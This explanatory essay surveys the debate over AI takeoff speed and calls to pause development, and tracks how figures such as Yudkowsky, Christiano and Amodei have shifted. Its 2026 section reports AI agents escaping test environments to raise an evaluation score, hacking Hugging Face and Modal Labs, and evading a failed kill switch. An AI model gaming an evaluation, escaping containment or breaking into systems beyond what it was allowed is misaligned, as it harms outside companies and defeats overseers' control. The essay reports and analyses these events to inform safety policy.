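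Shlegeris is right that the dragon story doesn't prove people would fail, but his objection doesn't show that they would succeed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky has data on how well alignment methods developed on weaker AI would work on AI that could take over, because no one can collect it until such an AI exists. Researchers can measure how well methods for one generation of models work on the next. A long run of good results would support Shlegeris, unless the models were merely getting better at recognising tests.

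Shlegeris makes a related criticism of the book as a whole. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that this would happen even if powerful AI had already changed the world for years before superintelligence arrived. He says the book hardly discusses this.

### What agreement about takeoff would leave unsettled

In their argument, Shlegeris's side and MIRI considered a three-year period of roughly human-level AI before superintelligence. One critic of MIRI thought such a period would make an AI takeover about a third as likely, while a MIRI writer asked whether it would change the conclusion at all. The critics' view therefore depends more on whether takeoff is sudden or gradual than MIRI's does. Evidence that a jump was coming should move the critics a long way towards MIRI's view, much further than evidence of a gradual takeoff would move MIRI towards theirs.

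A review in Lawfare identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Only the last is mainly about takeoff. Collier also disputes that a misaligned AI would succeed, because making biological weapons, for example, might take many slow experiments however intelligent the AI was. If so, there could be a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but still unable to take over, which would give people longer to learn from them.

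**How hard alignment is.** Two commenters on Shlegeris's review broadly agreed about the sequence of events but disagreed about whether alignment research could keep up. Both imagined using human-level AI to make its successors safe, and gave about a 25% chance that the leading developer would have more than a year's lead to spend on the work. One guessed that people would have about an even chance of avoiding a takeover even if developers put only about 5% of their effort into alignment work beyond what they needed commercially. The other thought it extremely unlikely that a system like today's could rapidly improve itself and remain aligned, and wanted to use human-level AI to help arrange a longer pause.

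**How much risk is acceptable.** MacAskill puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, and wants people to pursue many partial remedies at once. A commenter replied that 0.1% would be a comfortable level. To reach that level from 5%, the remedies would have to cut the risk 50-fold. Shlegeris, who has put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, also thinks society should demand an extremely low probability of extinction. He says AI developers are not on track to achieve one, but he still finds incremental measures much more promising than the book's proposals.

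**Whether a halt is feasible.** MacAskill worries that calls for a decades-long ban will make people give up on safety. He describes a potential donor who took the danger very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it. Christiano also thinks not building powerful AI is a hard policy problem, because it requires a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer. But Christiano doesn't think a gradual takeoff would leave much time. He expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, possibly months, and says there is a good chance a takeover would look like an abrupt coup.

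These disagreements are partly independent of takeoff, so people combine their views in different ways. MacAskill expects no sudden leap and opposes the book's programme, but thinks that being able to slow AI development later is extremely valuable. A commenter who compared their reviews says the journalist Kelsey Piper seems much more favourable to a ban than MacAskill or Shlegeris, although Shlegeris says the three have similar positions overall. Harms thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves relatively slowly, and would ideally have development go extremely slowly.

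Kokotajlo expects progress to be fairly continuous but so fast that no AI will try to take over and fail before one succeeds, and his group has proposed a long pause. Another commenter on Shlegeris's review thought alignment research was immature enough to justify a moratorium, even without the book's arguments about why alignment is hard. The commenter thought the field was at about the stage of alchemy and that it would be reckless to count on AI to make it a mature science within about three years.

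## Whether warning signs have led to action

Anyone who wants to wait for a danger sign before halting AI development is counting on people to act when the sign appears. In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that no sign would be clear enough to make people act. There was little evidence either way until 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

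### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so people glance at the others, who are also trying to look calm.

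Yudkowsky argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs, but that none will work like a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he can't recall ever hearing one when there was a real fire. People leave the building anyway because they know that everyone else has heard the alarm too and that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

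One reason warning signs may not lead to action is that an achievement seems less impressive once a machine has managed it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess takes less general intelligence than some had thought. Sceptics can say the same of any later achievement.

Experts also tend not to foresee a breakthrough until they are very close to it. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than Wright and Fermi did, so they are even less likely to foresee a breakthrough.

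Yudkowsky also considered what prominent AI researchers said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or being amazed by how smart their AI was. He thought any of these would happen only at the very end. He expected people to keep disagreeing through the last years or months, and concluded that anyone who waits for an alarm will act too late to help much "in the best case". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes this line.

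A reader replied that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. If so, people might be able to pick a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone in advance and train themselves to respond to it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets levels of capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

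In the smoke experiment, a student who leaves the room first risks only embarrassment. A company that stops first may also lose its lead, so even an alarm that everyone heard and believed might not make competing companies stop.

### The signs of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's post on AI building itself called for an option to slow development. Axios later described it as a call for a global pause, which is more than Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei wrote that month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

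The table lists the main signs that followed. The order of events doesn't prove that a sign caused the responses listed beside it.

| Date | Sign | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked outside companies | OpenAI stopped some work at once, and four weeks later announced that it had paused some training for two weeks | The White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord about ten weeks later |
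| 28 July | AI company employees asked for tools to slow development | OpenAI endorsed the idea, and Amodei called for slower progress about seven weeks later | The US took steps towards an incident hotline with China within about nine weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI slowed work on Astra at once, but released it within five weeks | US officials were still designing a process for reviewing models before release |
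| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted environment | OpenAI paused its most advanced training and resumed it after 11 days | The voluntary accord came within ten days |

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains.

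Anthropic then reviewed records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had also broken into real systems, according to a report on OpenAI's second pause by the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

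A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). The signers wanted the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. OpenAI's statement likewise put the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

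OpenAI went further on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability as the reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It was also expanding its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

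On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to cross the critical threshold. By 11 September the model was on sale. Demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The release didn't break OpenAI's rules, which require stronger safeguards once a model crosses the threshold but don't forbid releasing it. But anyone who had expected the threshold to be a stopping point would have gained at most five weeks.

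The September escape was less serious than the one in July, and OpenAI caught it faster. Its monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order and had cut frontier training off from the live internet.

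OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is the clearest case of a company's own test stopping a release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Amodei's two proposals

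In mid-September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

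He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably. Two months later, OpenAI announced its own programme of outside assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

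On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thought it was possible to build it safely.

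Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected these steps to cost it much.

### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects the next day. Its model predicts that a 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to one training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect (*Reacting to Dario's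 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

If a company delays one training run by six weeks, its researchers can keep improving algorithms and running experiments, so the model they eventually train will be better than the one they would have trained earlier. A waiting period, however, applies to every new model, so the AI systems doing research are always somewhat out of date. This slows each round of the feedback loop, and the delays add up, which would explain why the later milestone moves further.

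These figures are very uncertain medians. They also rest on the generous assumption that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland's group favours a much longer slowdown. Someone who doubted the exact numbers could still accept the comparison between delaying one run and delaying every model's use in research.

At the pace METR measured in November, the length of tasks AI can complete rises by about 47% in two months and by less than 2% in three days. It would have grown about 2.4-fold between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and 5 December. In September, Amodei aimed to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. On Lifland's figures, the 60 to 90 day wait would provide between a twelfth and a sixth of that. Amodei wants an official agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially, but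 when he proposed this, the law didn't exist and nearly three of his 6 to 12 months had already passed.

### A success for gradual progress

Supporters of waiting can point out that the signs came from AI too weak to cause a catastrophe, as Barak expected, and that companies learned from them. In July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all training and test runs in which models used tools. Two months later, the monitoring caught a smaller escape within minutes.

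Researchers may also learn more from a slowdown now than they would have earlier. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

The incidents also changed what companies asked for. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Yudkowsky's essay gives little reason to expect rivals to agree this much about a danger that has not yet done serious harm.

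Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a time before the end when people could say that AGI was close, and act on it, without fear of looking foolish. This looks wrong, at least within the AI industry, because by the autumn of 2026 the heads of several leading companies were openly discussing a slowdown. He did allow that the signs might become blatant very shortly before the end, so a defender of his essay could say that 2026 was such a time.

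### Signs that people argued away

He was more accurate in predicting that people would always be able to dispute the warning signs. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Outsiders doubted the companies' motives too. One headline asked whether Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents was "real worry or marketing", and a forum commenter suspected that OpenAI had paused to cover for disappointing finances.

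Such doubts are hard to settle because the people with the best information also have the most money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants regulation, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Rules that require audits and waiting periods might well favour large companies that can afford them. But a company can benefit from a warning that is also true, so the charge is relevant to who should write the rules but is little evidence of how dangerous AI is. Outside evaluators could help most here, because they could inform governments without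 profiting from the answer.

The word "pacing" also made agreement easier because it left out the hardest part, a halt. Amodei says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Axios pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but not stopping. OpenAI did stop its most advanced training in September, though for less than two weeks. From MIRI's point of view, these short interruptions were nothing like an early halt.

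On 23 September, Miotti published his appeal to governments not to wait for another warning shot. OpenAI announced its second escape two days later. Supporters of waiting might answer that a limited response was reasonable because neither incident came close to a catastrophe, and that a worse incident would bring a stronger response. The events of 2026 can't confirm or refute that prediction. Companies did show that they can pause their own work within hours, but it is still unclear whether anyone would make them keep it paused.

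### Governments and China

Governments moved more slowly than companies, and none halted AI development. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord President Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the accord creates no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. Europe was slower still: on 4 December, 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

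The US government probably had the means to do more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the government could already require companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. The simplest method would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers, leaving none for training new ones. Another would be to make them wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research, compared with two to three months in Amodei's plan. Preparation would make such rules cheaper and more effective. If they are right, most of the time needed to halt development within the United States would be spent deciding to do it.

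An international halt would also need China's participation. The clearest sign of a Chinese response is the incident hotline, which the White House took steps to establish during a state visit in September. The hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but it wouldn't slow AI development. China's state broadcaster covered OpenAI's second pause, and the Beijing newspaper's report presented the escapes as a warning about the real risks of highly capable agents. This coverage shows that the news reached a Chinese audience, but it is little evidence of what the government will do.

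Amodei treats competition with China as a reason not to pause, while Lifland draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States can't do it alone. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

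## Who has changed their mind

Several people in the takeoff debate now hold positions they once rejected. In the clearest cases, the person stated one view on a known date, later stated a different one, and explained why. Other cases only look like a change of mind, because the person found a new argument for an old conclusion or critics misread the earlier position.

People have also changed their minds about different questions. Someone can come to expect superintelligence sooner without changing their view of how takeoff would go once it began. They can also come to favour a halt without changing either forecast.

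### MIRI

Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call alignment.

MIRI changed course again twenty years later. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In 2023, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had previously placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had reversed this view because it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because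 politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. MIRI then said in its communications strategy that its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Yudkowsky and Soares also came to think that people shouldn't try to align superintelligence at their current level of ability. They would rather people enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. One person at MIRI disagreed on record with the wider change of strategy, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

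These are real policy changes, but neither of MIRI's reasons concerns whether takeoff will be sudden or gradual. The clearest concession about AI itself is Yudkowsky's on neural networks. He doubted their potential for years, and Collier credits him with admitting that this was a mistake.

He doesn't seem to have made a similar concession about how long AI would spend near human level. When Collier wrote that his "village idiot to Einstein" prediction had failed, he replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff, which doesn't address whether the prediction was wrong. In *The Problem*, MIRI still says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. It cites Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go is a single game with a clear score, and AI took years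 to cross the human range in mathematics.

MIRI has changed its public argument but not its stated view of takeoff. Between 2005 and 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an AI would rapidly improve itself and that its values would change beyond recognition in the process. *The Problem* makes five key points: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligence will probably pursue goals, these will probably be the wrong goals, this would be lethal, and strong enough policy could prevent it. None of them mentions self-improvement, but MIRI has not said that it now considers an intelligence explosion unlikely.

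Collier sees this pattern as a failure to learn. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and he thought the danger would come from its values changing suddenly as it improved itself. By 2025 the technology had changed, and he and Soares reached the same conclusion with a different argument, that the danger comes from the opaque training process that produces neural networks.

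MIRI's answer, that the conclusion never needed a fast takeoff, is coherent but needs further support. Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion is 90% likely and would kill everyone with 95% probability, while AI without an explosion would do so with 40% probability. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 90%. If the person later lowers the chance of an explosion to 30%, the chance of catastrophe should fall to about 57%. It would stay near 90% only if AI were about as deadly without an explosion as with one. That claim needs a separate argument, which Collier thinks the book doesn't provide.

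In a related argument, one commenter on MIRI's communications strategy complained that MIRI makes almost no new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe it expects, so nobody can check its theory in time. Yudkowsky has answered that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them. A defender compared this to the work of climate scientists, who can predict the climate of 2100 without predicting the weather two months ahead. Another commenter replied that climate scientists also predict the climate of 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be on the way.

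Someone else brought up Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed that people would fly because birds could, although his designs looked little like later aircraft. The analogy is a fair defence of the claim that superintelligence is possible. It is weaker support for the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because there is no existing example equivalent to the bird.

### Christiano, Karnofsky and MacAskill

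Christiano has substantially changed his view of how soon superintelligence could arrive. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed. His main short-term worry was that AI was increasingly automating its own development.

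In 2022 he had also given fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, but he was using his definition based on world output. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, there would have been no time for an earlier four-year doubling, so takeoff would count as fast. A one-in-three chance of that fits within the 40% to 50% he later gave to fast takeoff. His forecast of the date could therefore change dramatically without altering his estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is.

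Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also thinks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano did say there was very little chance of a transition that looks smooth, but he was talking about how well society would get through it and whether people would need to slow it down. He wasn't predicting that some measure of AI ability would jump.

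His policy position has changed more clearly. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, which he heads, described its plan for conditional company commitments as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. Critics complained that he wasn't publicly calling for a stop. In the 2026 interview, he argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

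The length of such a pause would depend on the condition for ending it. Patel's summary mentions only security, while Mowshowitz describes a pause until both security and alignment are ready. A company might need months or years to improve its security. Alignment could take much longer, since Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A pause that lasted until both were ready would be much closer to what MIRI wants.

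Karnofsky supported conditional pauses in 2023. Later statements by him on takeoff or halting are hard to find, so there is no evidence that he has changed his mind.

MacAskill set out his most detailed position in 2025. His best guess was that once AI had fully automated AI research, it would produce three to five years of progress, at the then-current pace, in one year. He put the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10% to 20% and said he could easily change his mind. He also wanted society to have more ways to slow an intelligence explosion, and he supported government monitoring of computing power.

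A MIRI writer who criticised MacAskill thought his views had changed a lot, because the writer remembered him as mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes. MacAskill replied that his 2015 book *Doing Good Better* had named preventing such catastrophes as a top priority. His views therefore had at least some continuity, and much of the apparent change came from the critic's impression of his earlier views. No statement from 2026 shows whether that year's acceleration changed his best guess.

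### The authors of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's group already expected a fast takeoff when it published *AI 2027*, so its views have recently changed mainly on policy. In August 2026, Rodriguez and Cox summarised an interview in which Kokotajlo argued for the group's "Plan A", roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. The extra time would let people solve alignment, share AI's benefits and avoid concentrating power in a few hands.

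By 1 December, the group wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a deal. The deal could follow Plan A or "Plan S", Lifland's name for MIRI's draft treaty. The group still ultimately aims to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, but it now emphasises an immediate first step.

Lifland doesn't say what, if anything, made the group favour starting with a pause. A natural explanation would be that the group had sharply shortened its forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. If so, the group changed its position because it thought less time remained, not because it had changed its view about jumps.

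### Amodei

Amodei's position changed over the course of 2026, and he explained most of the steps as he took them.

| Date | Measures he favoured | His view of slowing or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| January | Mainly transparency laws and limits on chip exports | Stopping or even substantially slowing AI was untenable |
| June | Mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a model's release | Stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps fairly soon |
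| September | Slower progress across the industry | An extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but companies should not halt |
| November | Waiting periods, and government power to block training as well as release | A pause was infeasible and undesirable |

In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* criticised people who had called for extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. He also argued that if democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian ones would carry on, and he saw no way of convincing them to stop. One reader thought he was applying a double standard. Amodei had dismissed confident theories of misalignment because AI is hard to predict, but he seemed confident in his predictions about international cooperation, which may be just as hard to predict.

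By June, Amodei thought that new evidence justified binding rules. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He compared the rules he wanted to those for aircraft. If AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he wrote, governments might need to go further, but they shouldn't do so before the evidence supported it.

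In September, Amodei decided that the industry had to slow down, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face incident. This was a clear change in his position on policy, and he also changed his view of how fast AI was advancing. He had always said that stronger measures should wait for stronger evidence, and his new position is consistent with that.

Amodei kept his argument about authoritarian states when he changed his mind. He wanted to slow down without giving up the American lead, and in November he still gave those states as a reason not to pause. He might even say he still rejects a substantial slowdown, depending on how much delay counts as substantial.

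Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic's proposed delay is tiny. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50. If AI went through six more generations before becoming dangerous, which he considers an optimistic assumption, six such waits would total 12 weeks.

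### Patel and Erdil

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast within a few months. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. In early 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, and by 2030.

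Patel has changed his mind about takeoff as well as dates, and now thinks automated AI research would compress a great deal of progress into one year. He was impressed by AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, and by METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. But much of AI research depends on judgement that a computer can't easily check, so rapid progress in mathematics may not carry over to all of it.

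Patel (2026) still holds his older objection to fast timelines. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thinks people are wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. His new view requires only that AI become very good at AI research first, because it could then find ways to supply whatever abilities are missing.

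Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has stayed much more sceptical, though he seems to have moved too. In a 2025 episode of Patel's podcast called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. In their comparison, very capable AI would likewise be only one part of a larger transformation.

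In a debate with Kokotajlo in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That is about 15 years sooner than his previous view, if the earlier title stated it fairly, but titles are often simpler than forecasts. It isn't clear what changed his mind.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this difference isn't huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case. Their forecasts for 2027 are easier to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

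### "Continuous but fast"

Many of these people now take seriously the possibility that AI will go far beyond human ability within a few years, without any single leap. Kokotajlo expects roughly that, Christiano gives it a substantial probability, and MacAskill's best guess is a milder version. They agree more that progress will be fast than that it will be continuous. Yudkowsky hasn't said that he now expects smooth progress, and MIRI has only stopped relying on a sudden jump in its public arguments. Erdil still thinks a fast takeoff this decade is unlikely.

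People also mean very different things by "fast". Three to five years of progress in one year would be an enormous acceleration, but it might still leave AI well short of the superintelligence that Kokotajlo expects in 2027, and governments would have more time to respond.

The disagreement about halting has narrowed in places. Christiano now wants companies to pause one important kind of research, and Kokotajlo's group would accept MIRI's treaty. Others turned out to be closer than they had thought. After a long exchange in 2025 about MacAskill's review, the MIRI writer concluded that he and MacAskill probably agreed on most of what matters for policy, including extensive monitoring of computing power and the possibility that governments will someday want a halt. Neither had changed his mind about takeoff, and MacAskill hadn't confirmed every point.

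People who are equally worried about AI still disagree about stopping it. Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, since they would hardly forget about something so valuable. She wrote the piece because people around her kept disagreeing with her on both points.

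Much disagreement remains. Amodei and Lifland, for example, both think AI is already speeding up its own development and could soon become very dangerous, but Amodei proposes short waiting periods while Lifland wants a pause.
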